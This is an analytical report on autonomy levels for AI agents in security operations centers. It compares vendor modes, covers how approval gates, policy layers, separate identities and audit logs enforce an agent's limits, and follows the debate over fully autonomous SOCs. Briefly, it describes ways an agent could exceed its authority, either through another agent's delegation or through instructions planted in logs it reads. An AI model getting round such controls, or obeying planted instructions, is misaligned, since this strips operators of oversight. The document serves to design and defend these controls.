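Defender's treatment of domain controllers is hard to place on any published scale because it may act on them with less evidence than on other machines, but it doesn't fully isolate them automatically. Microsoft's *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) explains that critical machines have less routine activity, so a weak signal on one of them means more.

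This works only if Defender correctly identifies the domain controller. It classifies critical machines automatically, but trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's analysis from May 2026, advises checking the result, because the software might otherwise treat a critical machine as a candidate for full isolation. Exceptions written for manual isolation, such as a backup program that stays connected, now also apply to automatic isolation, according to the same analysis, though whoever wrote them probably assumed an analyst would be isolating the machine.

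The five levels may be changing. Microsoft (2026) announced that from early September, automated investigation would no longer run as a separate feature on endpoints, because always-on antivirus protection already did the same work. The announcement doesn't mention the automation levels, so it is unclear which actions the semi settings still hold for approval.

### Modes in Darktrace and D3 Morpheus

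Darktrace's Autonomous Response has two main modes. In human confirmation mode, a person must approve each response, and in autonomous mode the software acts alone. Customers can restrict it to certain hours, devices or events. Darktrace reports that many organizations start with human confirmation and switch within weeks. Its product page includes no information on which mode is the default, who may change the mode or what the software logs.

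Letting the software act without approval only at certain hours is useful because approvals are slowest at night. Darktrace describes an early-morning attack by the XorDDoS botnet on a customer using human confirmation mode. There was probably nobody around to approve the response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace sells the autonomous mode and has an interest in this story, but the failure is what we would expect when a response needs approval and nobody is there to give it. A SOC could let the software isolate laptops without approval only between midnight and six. The software's autonomy level would then change twice a day, so a single number would be wrong for part of each day.

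A setting can also be on without covering the machines that matter, so a manager might truthfully call a product autonomous despite gaps in its coverage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Evzona, 2026) describes a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer that had enabled Autonomous Response but had not fully configured it on the affected devices. The attacker was active for several days and encrypted thousands of files.

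D3 Security's *What Are Autonomy Modes?* (July 2026) defines four modes for D3 Morpheus, a SOC agent product. A customer chooses a mode for each class of alert. In Deterministic mode, the product follows fixed rules without AI judgment. In AI-Assisted mode, it recommends a response and a person approves each action. In AI-Led mode, it acts alone except on commands tagged as high-risk. In Autonomous mode, it handles the whole response within limits people set beforehand. Every mode produces the same kind of record for each incident. D3 doesn't specify a default mode or who may switch modes.

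Shuja placed Morpheus at Level 2, where nothing happens without human approval, although two of its four modes let it act without approval. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on how a customer configures the product.

This table matches the settings to Zeltser's levels:

| Setting | What waits for a person | Nearest level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, no automated response** | Everything | 0 | AI may still raise the alert |
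| **Defender, semi, all folders** | Changes to files | 2 | Isolation doesn't wait |
| **Defender, other semi settings** | Changes to files in some folders | 3 | The limit is a file's location, not the harm a mistake could do |
| **Defender, full** | Nothing | 4 | Domain controllers get only partial containment |
| **Darktrace, human confirmation** | Every response | 2 | The customer may have limited it to some devices or hours |
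| **Darktrace, autonomous** | Nothing within the customer's limits | 3 or 4 | Depends on those limits |
| **Morpheus, Deterministic** | Whatever the rules hold back | 0 | A rule may isolate a machine without asking |
| **Morpheus, AI-Assisted** | Every response action | 2 | Close match |
| **Morpheus, AI-Led** | High-risk commands | 3 | The customer sets it by alert, not by action class |
| **Morpheus, Autonomous** | Anything the preset limits hold back | 3 or 4 | Depends on those limits |

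In our example, choosing a mode by alert class gives the laptop and the domain controller the same mode, because both raise the same kind of ransomware alert. The risk tags then have to distinguish the two machines, which they can't do if they depend only on the command, since "isolate" would carry the same tag for both.

In some products, the verdict also serves as the approval. AgileBlue's *Leverage The Power of Autonomous Response* describes a device setting that isolates a machine as soon as a person or an automated process marks a related case as malicious. An analyst may therefore take a machine offline while thinking they are only updating a record.

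### From a row to an enforced limit

Suppose the SOC has promoted our agent, so it may now isolate up to five workstations per incident after a high-confidence detection. Reavis insists that technology must enforce limits like these, because a policy that confines an AI to development systems is meaningless if the AI can reach production. Several controls have to work together to enforce the agent's new limits.

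The first is the agent's identity. The same agent might also clean up old firewall rules, with different permissions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends a separate identity for each workflow, holding only that row's permissions, and advises against letting the agent choose which identity to use. With one combined identity, the agent would have the most permissive row's permissions in everything it does. If a SOC can't separate the identities, it should run the agent, for each class of action, at the most restrictive level recorded in any of the agent's rows.

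BlinkOps, an automation vendor, documents that its command for isolating a machine through Defender requires the Machine.Isolate permission. The permission covers the action, and the caller supplies the machine's ID. The permission alone doesn't distinguish a laptop from a domain controller, so the SOC needs another control that does.

Reavis describes that control as a layer between the agent and the tool. The layer checks each proposed action against written limits, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It would allow our agent's request to isolate a fifth laptop but send a request for a sixth, or for any server, to the incident response lead. The layer has to keep its own count of isolated laptops and look up each machine's type in the inventory. If it relied on the agent's description, it would let through a request to isolate a domain controller with a misleading name. Because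 the layer is outside the agent, its limits apply even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

Requests that need a person's approval go into a queue, and the agent must have no other way to carry out the action. In Zeltser's example, an agent needs approval to delete emails. The SOC removes the agent's own permission to delete, and the email product holds each request until a person approves it.

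The queue also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, and products differ here. Microsoft's file requests count as rejected if they lapse. Triage Warden's *Policies Guide*, which documents a small SOC automation project, has a sample configuration that automatically approves low-level requests after five minutes. This is a timed veto, although the setting is listed under "approvals". The sample puts isolation in a higher approval category, but editing one line could move it down. Microsoft also offers a setting, off by default, that automatically approves pending actions against certain groups of malicious emails. Because of settings like these, an auditor can't assume that a person approved an action logged as "approved".

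Many SOCs will find that their tools can't do all this. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Where a product can't, the SOC can add a manual check and record the remaining risk. If that doesn't work, it should lower the agent's level to one it can enforce. This last rule is probably the most useful, because it keeps the matrix from showing more control than the SOC has.

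Finally, the logs have to show who acted. Zeltser wants each entry to give the time, the data the AI looked at or altered, the outcome and any human approval or refusal. Existing tools can make it hard to tell even who acted. When Defender disables an account in Active Directory, it acts by default through the domain controller's own system account. A search Microsoft published for these events returns both accounts that people disabled through Defender and accounts that attack disruption disabled, so an investigator who ran only that search couldn't tell whether a person or the software had made the decision.

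### When one agent can call another

Suppose our SOC has an investigating agent that can only read logs and a response agent that can isolate machines. If the response agent isolates whatever the investigating agent names, the investigating agent can in effect isolate the domain controller, even though its own permissions allow only reading. An attacker who plants false evidence in the logs then needs to deceive only the investigating agent.

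Zeltser's rule is that delegation cannot expand authority, so an agent may not use another agent to do anything it couldn't do itself. Giving each agent its own identity doesn't enforce this, because a response agent that isolates a machine at another agent's request does so under its own valid identity. The system that runs the agents has to pass along which agent made the original request and check that agent's permissions too.

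A strict reading of the rule would forbid a common design. Futurum's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* describes a system in which red agents look for weaknesses, blue agents investigate, green agents make corrections, and an orchestrator routes work among them. A blue agent's finding is supposed to lead to a green agent's action. This seems compatible with Zeltser's purpose if the green agent works within its own limits and a person, or a check outside both agents, decides whether the evidence justifies the action, but it isn't if the finding alone triggers the action.

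Microsoft promises human sign-off for every high-impact action in Perception. The United Nations University, in an assessment of the preview version, more cautiously describes the documented control as one that *can* require approval for such actions. It also lists assigned identities for agents, role-based controls and session records that include approvals and human interventions. These are the right controls for tracing a handover, but someone still has to decide which actions count as high-impact. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four blue agents and a Recon Agent became generally available in November, so there is little experience yet with the handover to green agents in ordinary use.

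The same problem arises between products from different companies. Darktrace can use Defender or CrowdStrike to isolate a machine. A SOC that exempts its servers from Defender's automatic responses should therefore test what happens when Darktrace sends the isolation command.

### When a grant expires or the model changes

When a row in Zeltser's matrix expires, every grant above Level 2 drops to Level 2 until the accountable person renews the row. The workflow continues, but a person must approve each action, including reads. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient so that the accountable person will renew the row, revise it or end the AI's role.

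Expiry could severely delay our agent. If an investigation takes 20 log searches and an analyst needs a minute to approve each one, the agent must wait 20 minutes before it can request isolation. At 200 documents a minute, the ransomware would encrypt 4,000 in that time. A SOC might reasonably let log searches continue after expiry and remove only the agent's power to isolate, although that departs from the template. It should at least avoid setting the expiry date on a holiday weekend.

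Reavis suggests another kind of demotion, in which an agent at Level 3 drops automatically to Level 1 if it behaves abnormally or a security incident is under way. The first condition makes sense for any agent, but the second would defeat the purpose of an isolation agent, which has work to do only when there may be an incident. An analyst would have to approve each isolation just when speed matters most.

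Zeltser says a change of model should also reopen the decision, since the agent earned its level with the old model and may behave differently with the new one. Unlike expiry, a model change has no stated fallback, so the agent could keep isolating laptops while the accountable person reviews the decision. Dropping the agent to Level 2 as soon as the model changes would be safer.

However, a SOC may not know that the model has changed. Microsoft says it maintains its attack disruption models through continuous engineering and validation rather than fixed releases. It tests new detectors before broad release, which lowers the risk, but the customer still has no clear moment to review the permission. For a product like this, regular expiry dates and tests on a spare machine are more dependable than waiting for a version number to change.

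Zeltser recommends measuring the time from a warning sign to a new setting. Suppose the agent's second false isolation of the quarter happens on a Monday, the SOC manager demotes the agent to Level 2 on Wednesday, and an engineer changes the permission the following Monday. For the five days after the demotion, the matrix lists the agent at Level 2, but the agent can still isolate laptops by itself.

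### How many organizations have a policy

The 2026 SANS AI Survey, as cited in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, found that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. These figures cover generative AI in general, from analysts asking a chatbot to explain a command to agents that can isolate machines. Even a strict policy may not be enforced in the tools. Reavis estimates, from conversations with practitioners and industry surveys, that most organizations deploying AI agents do not technically enforce autonomy boundaries. This estimate is rougher evidence than the survey figures, but it addresses enforcement directly.

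Gartner forecasts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027. It doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the number, and the forecast covers all enterprise agents, not just those in SOCs. The forecast also counts organizations that give up on an agent and switch it off together with those that demote it, for example by making it ask before isolating laptops. The second group may be using its controls properly, and Zeltser lists the first demotion as a normal stage in adopting the matrix.

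## The dispute over a fully autonomous security operations center

Hardly anyone in the dispute over the "autonomous SOC" wants a security operations center with no staff, and most participants would let software isolate an infected laptop without human approval. Much of the argument comes from the word "autonomous", which can mean that the center has no staff or only that software can act without approval for each action. People who agree on the meaning still disagree about whether software should isolate a machine like the domain controller without approval.

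### The case against a SOC without people

The best-known attack on the idea is Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, which the analyst Allie Mellen wrote in October 2022. Mellen takes "autonomous" to mean operating without direct human control. Automation works well on simple, repeatable jobs such as processing sales orders, but a SOC's inputs keep changing because attackers change their methods. Each step a team adds to a playbook narrows the cases it fits, and Mellen reports that most teams get little value from SOAR after the first five to ten playbooks. Mellen argues that computers win at chess because both players accept the same rules, whereas security software has to work within rules set by its designers while attackers look for gaps in them.

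Gartner published "Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC" in December 2024. RIEDEL Networks' *Predict 2025*, a download page for the report, quotes Gartner's view that people will always contribute critical skills. Three months after the report came out, Gartner's Pete Shoard argued in Nation Thailand that complete automation would require flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve, and that ten new problems appear in the time it takes a team to automate one thing. He also thinks people understand their organization and its office dynamics better than machines do.

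The accuracy argument would also rule out human SOCs, since none of them is flawless. A company deciding whether to hand over a task would compare the software's mistakes with those of its analysts. Shoard's point about knowing the organization is stronger.

In *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud and a former Gartner analyst, gives three reasons against a fully autonomous SOC. First, he argues that much of what a SOC needs to know exists only in particular people's heads. Second, the recorded data is often poor. For example, a vendor may plan to look up machines in an inventory last updated in 2008. Our agent would depend on such an inventory to tell a domain controller from a workstation. Third, he argues that attackers adapt faster than automated defenses. He limits these arguments to the near future and calls himself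 an optimist about the long term.

SentinelOne and SIRP, which both sell SOC software, take positions in between. SentinelOne prefers to ask what kind of autonomy is desirable and how much of it is achievable. Shuja, SIRP's chief executive, rejects Gartner's "never" and considers reaching Level 4 an engineering problem. But Shuja would stop at Level 4, because security decisions involve privacy, business effects and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable.

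It is hard to tell where Shuja's moral line falls, because people still set policy at Level 5 and software already handles most incidents at Level 4. SIRP's own product could even isolate the domain controller without approval if its confidence was high enough. Shuja's argument is strongest for situations that no policy anticipated, where someone has to weigh one harm against another on the spot.

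Reavis also rejects Level 5, but only for enterprises today, and uses the term differently, to mean AI that sets its own goals. Better technology or controls could change Reavis's position but not Shuja's.

### Whether attacks outrun approval

In 2026, several vendors and security executives argued that defenders no longer have time to wait for a person. Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, calls for response at machine speed, "without a human in the loop," in SC Media's *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues more cautiously that older security models depend on having time to validate, escalate and decide, and that this delay becomes the weakness when software can find a flaw, exploit it and move through a network by itself. Jason Dewez, the security chief at Fiserv, endorses machine-speed containment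 in a 2026 press release from the network security vendor ExtraHop.

Breakout time, the usual measure of attack speed, is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or higher privileges. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's figures for 2025, an average of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. According to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a second vendor measured an average of 34 minutes for the same year, and neither vendor shares the underlying data.

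The table compares CrowdStrike's figures with response times from earlier in our example.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| **Fastest breakout** | 27 seconds |
| **Microsoft's isolation at QNET, without approval** | 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert |
| **The same isolation with a five-minute approval** | About 7 minutes |
| **Average breakout** | 29 minutes |
| **Average wait before anyone acts on an alert, in the survey Shuja cites** | 56 minutes |

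An analyst who answers within five minutes is well ahead of the average attacker, but a SOC that takes 56 minutes is far behind. The fastest attacker breaks out before even the automatic isolation takes effect. Removing the approval step therefore matters most when nobody is there to answer, and against attacks that break out in two to seven minutes. The average breakout time doesn't show how common those attacks are. The comparison also favors the defenders, because breakout time is measured from the attacker's first foothold and the first alert may come later.

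MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, doesn't think AI is the reason attacks have sped up. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT existed, and in 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Aubley's evidence includes an 89% annual rise in AI-enabled incidents, but that figure measures the number of attacks, not their speed.

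MalwareTech also argues that the delay often comes from outside the SOC. Other departments may have to agree on the response, and if that takes 30 minutes, an attacker who needs 29 will finish first even if the SOC reaches its verdict instantly. This is a good objection to products that only triage alerts, but a weaker one to our agent, which can itself isolate the machine.

MalwareTech cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in three of ten attempts. Stronger models have followed, so that failure rate is a poor guide to the models attackers could use now. MalwareTech considers AI-automated attacks extremely rare, whereas EM360Tech mentions reports from Google and Anthropic of attacks that were 80–90% autonomous under human guidance. Both could be right, since a few documented cases don't show that such attacks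 are common. For the laptop, it hardly matters whether a script or a language model is behind a fast attack, because the time to respond is the same.

MalwareTech, a fierce critic of AI SOCs, would rather prevent attacks than react to them, for example by storing credentials where an intruder can't reach them. But when an alert is almost certainly genuine, as with credential theft, MalwareTech wants the software to isolate the machine and lock the account immediately, before anyone investigates. Aubley, an executive who wants no human in the loop, would still have people review and approve the isolation of high-value systems such as domain controllers.

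### What remains once the word is fixed

The parties are answering three questions: whether software can do the work, whether it should have the authority to act, and whether "autonomous" means that no people are involved or that no one approves each action. Gartner (2026) warns of a related confusion between an agent's ability to act and the access an organization gives it.

The table separates the two meanings of "autonomous".

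| Who | A SOC without people | Software that acts without approval for each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Forrester** | Rejects it | Sees value in a playbook that isolates a machine, where the case fits |
| **Gartner** | Rejects it | Has a level for it, with guardrails |
| **Chuvakin** | Rejects it for the near future | Wants some of it eventually |
| **SentinelOne** | Many years away at best | Includes an automatic quarantine at Level 1 |
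| **Shuja** | Rejects Level 5, even with people setting policy | Aims for it in most incidents |
| **Reavis** | Keeps people in charge of today's systems | Accepts it within boundaries |
| **Aubley** | Wants people to govern the software | Wants it, except on high-value systems |
| **MalwareTech** | Keeps the SOC as the last line of defense | Wants it for clearly malicious alerts |

Nobody in the table proposes removing people now, so "pipe dream" and "journey" mostly describe different things. The second column shows considerable agreement about the laptop. Chuvakin is the most hesitant. Cybersecurity Dive reports that at a Gartner conference he described autonomous response to intrusions as plausible but risky, though he wants machines to fix some problems themselves in the far future.

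Buyers use "autonomous" just as loosely. Mitra, in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, a post for the security software company Splunk, cites a survey in which 56% of organizations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years. In the same research, 84% described their own approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. Some respondents may expect rapid change, but many may well have meant a SOC that still has analysts and human oversight, since Mitra's own "trusted autonomous SOC" keeps both.

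Disagreement remains about high-impact actions. Shuja's Level 4 would let software take some of them alone within governed boundaries, while Aubley would require approval. Upendra Mardikar, security chief at the financial company TIAA, went further, telling the Gartner conference that a human has to be in the loop.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The October 2026 benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* shows how much an agent's results depend on its design. The benchmark replayed four days of recorded activity, which produced 225 alerts from an attack and 1,022 harmless ones. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Having an agent review its own verdict made results worse. In one design, the review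 corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

The researchers then had one agent commit to a verdict, a second challenge it and a third judge between them, and they required stronger evidence before closing an alert. With the same underlying model, this system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A small open-weight model did almost as well in the same setup.

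That is a large improvement, but the test is narrow. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, mostly from early scanning, and only two alerts involved an attacker gaining higher privileges. The researchers also tested the new design on the same alerts that had exposed faults in the old designs. The result is good evidence that software can do routine triage, but weak evidence about how it would handle an attack on a domain controller.

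Agents have done worse after a break-in. In the July 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 23 models on average made 75.4% of the expected findings about the intrusion itself, but only 58.8% of those about the mechanisms attackers leave behind to get back in. An agent that cleaned our laptop and reconnected it could easily have missed one of these mechanisms. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark didn't cover isolation.

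Companies already use agents for investigation on a large scale. Microsoft reports that its internal security team's agents autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents. Security Point Break (2026) cites 120 days of Microsoft production data from customer environments, in which an agent had 80.1% precision on alerts, so about one in five of its positive verdicts was wrong. That precision is useful for finding cases to review, but it is far below the 99% that Microsoft requires before its software isolates a machine. Neither figure is evidence that the agents respond without approval.

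Vectra AI reports a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which an AI SOC vendor commissioned. About 40% already ran AI in their SOC. Their answers on what the AI may do were:

| Permission | Share of teams running AI |
|---|---|
| **Read-only triage** | 13% |
| **Recommends actions that a person carries out** | 44% |
| **Carries out low-risk actions automatically** | 30% |
| **Carries out medium-risk actions automatically too** | 13% |

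At 57% of the teams, a person still reviews every verdict. Vectra AI stresses that only 30% automate even low-risk actions, but the remaining 13% must automate them too, which brings the total to 43%. That is a large minority, but only about 43 teams. One company's engineers reported at the Black Hat conference in August that they had abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy in production for a more bounded design.

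QNET is the clearest documented case here of software containing an attack without approval. Microsoft's software isolated one computer under narrow conditions and didn't handle the rest of the incident. None of these deployments would reach Level 4 on Shuja's scale.

### Which objections depend on ability

Mellen's argument about playbooks no longer holds for current agents, because they don't need a predefined sequence that matches the case. The broader claim that technology can't go beyond what its designers foresaw is also hard to defend now. The Cipher Brief describes how Anthropic's Claude found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review.

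Mellen's concerns have changed too. In 2022, the complaint was that the software was too rigid. In August 2026 coverage that Vectra AI quotes, Mellen tells buyers to examine accuracy and repeatability, because "It's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way." Both complaints are about ability, and buyers can test the newer one by giving an agent the same alert several times.

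Shoard's demand for flawless accuracy looks weaker when compared with the accuracy of human analysts. According to Vectra AI, AWS researchers estimate that experienced analysts working under time pressure recognize roughly 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, while the researchers' own response agent recognized 97.1% and rejected 73.4%. Because the human figures are estimates and AWS was testing its own agent, the comparison doesn't prove that the agent is better, but it suggests that both make mistakes.

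Chuvakin's point about unwritten knowledge has held up better because it concerns access to information. Even a more capable model has no way to find out that students use a particular tunneling service if nobody has recorded it. Gartner's *Innovation Insight* (2025) predicts that agents will learn some of this by working alongside analysts and retain it when staff leave. That would reduce the problem over time, but someone still has to supply the knowledge first.

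Attackers who adapt also remain a problem, since they can use better models too. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers could plant instructions in the data its agent reads, as Security Point Break notes.

Objections about authority apply however accurate the agent is. Even if the agent is certain, and correct, that ransomware is running on the domain controller, somebody still has to decide whether to take the controller offline and lose the company's logins, or keep it running and risk the company's files. However, the more capable the agent is, the more harm it does to wait for an approver who adds nothing. Computer Weekly calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability", and SANS quotes Allen Westley's warning that "Visible approval is not always meaningful authority."

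Computer Weekly instead recommends that people define boundaries, check outcomes and intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. It sets four conditions for trusting software to act: the software understands the machine and what depends on it, its permissions are narrow, people can quickly reverse its actions, and they can see why it acted. A SOC can probably meet all four for the laptop, which supports autonomy there. For the domain controller, reversal may fail because nobody can log in to release it, so the same conditions weigh against autonomy.

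### Agent washing and the search for a neutral scale

Complaints about "agent washing", or relabeled automation, are common in security, and Gartner (2026) also warns of it in supply chain software. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, describes a market flooded with pitches for "autonomous" defenses and is extremely skeptical of them. Vendors repeat the warning too. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* highlights Gartner's cautions about agent washing and mentions that Gartner lists Dropzone as a sample vendor.

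Gartner puts market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1–5%, according to Vectra AI, while 65% of organizations in Mitra's survey say they already use agentic AI in security operations. The populations differ, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless people are using the labels for different things.

Autonomy levels can make agent washing easier or harder, depending on what they measure. If a vendor renames a playbook an "agent", the product may appear to move up SentinelOne's scale, which bases its levels on technology. It would stay at the same level on Zeltser's scale, because the same person still approves the same actions. Vendors can also exaggerate their position on a permission scale, but a buyer can check the claim by seeing whether a laptop stays connected until somebody approves disconnecting it.

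Vendors also gain by defining the scales they use to sell their products, because even an honest scale can favor what its author builds. On Shuja's levels, no competitor ranks above SIRP's own product, and three of the six frameworks that Vectra AI compares follow a vendor's product roadmap.

The vendors reply that buyers need a common vocabulary, even an imperfect one. Shuja argues that SAE's driving levels succeeded through clear definitions rather than technical innovation, denies wanting to own the category, and invites others to criticize and extend the framework. SentinelOne also welcomes debate about its model and considers any staged scale better than an all-or-nothing argument. This is a fair defense of having a scale, since without one buyers have only the word "autonomous" to go on. But at least eleven scales are in circulation, and each new one makes it less likely that any will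 become common. The need for a common vocabulary is an equally good reason for a vendor to adopt someone else's scale.

The Agentic SOC Alliance, which ExtraHop launched on July 22, 2026, has 15 founding members, including direct competitors such as CrowdStrike, Dropzone AI, Intezer and Prophet Security. ExtraHop announced that the alliance would "define and standardize" a new operating model for SOCs, but the published outline contains no autonomy levels and doesn't specify which actions need approval. It describes an architecture with three layers. "Context" is the evidence that agents use, "harness" is the software that controls them, and "model" is the AI that reasons. The harness handles permissions, approval requests and audit records, so it could enforce a rule that an agent must ask before isolating a domain controller.

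The alliance may also not be neutral. ExtraHop's *A Founding Member of the Agentic SOC Alliance* calls the alliance an independent coalition, with working groups led by security chiefs and coordinated by Edward Amoroso of the research firm TAG Infosphere. But ExtraHop sells data for the context layer, which it describes as the foundation for everything else. Microsoft, SentinelOne, Darktrace and SIRP aren't on the member list.

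No standards body appears to be writing autonomy levels for SOCs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is drafting security controls for single agents and groups of agents, and a related US initiative covers agent security, interoperability and identity. Vectra AI finds that every major government or standards document on agentic AI so far deals with securing agents, not using them to run a SOC.

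Researchers or an industry association may provide the closest thing to a neutral scale. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, but he offered the six levels only as a draft for discussion. Vectra AI recommends a five-level framework published in July 2026 in *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal. The framework's level names match those of Mohsin and colleagues, so the paper is probably the final version of their 2025 paper. Peer review gives it more standing than a vendor's white paper, but a journal doesn't maintain a scale or rule on disputed cases the way SAE's committee does when a carmaker advertises "Level 2-Plus".
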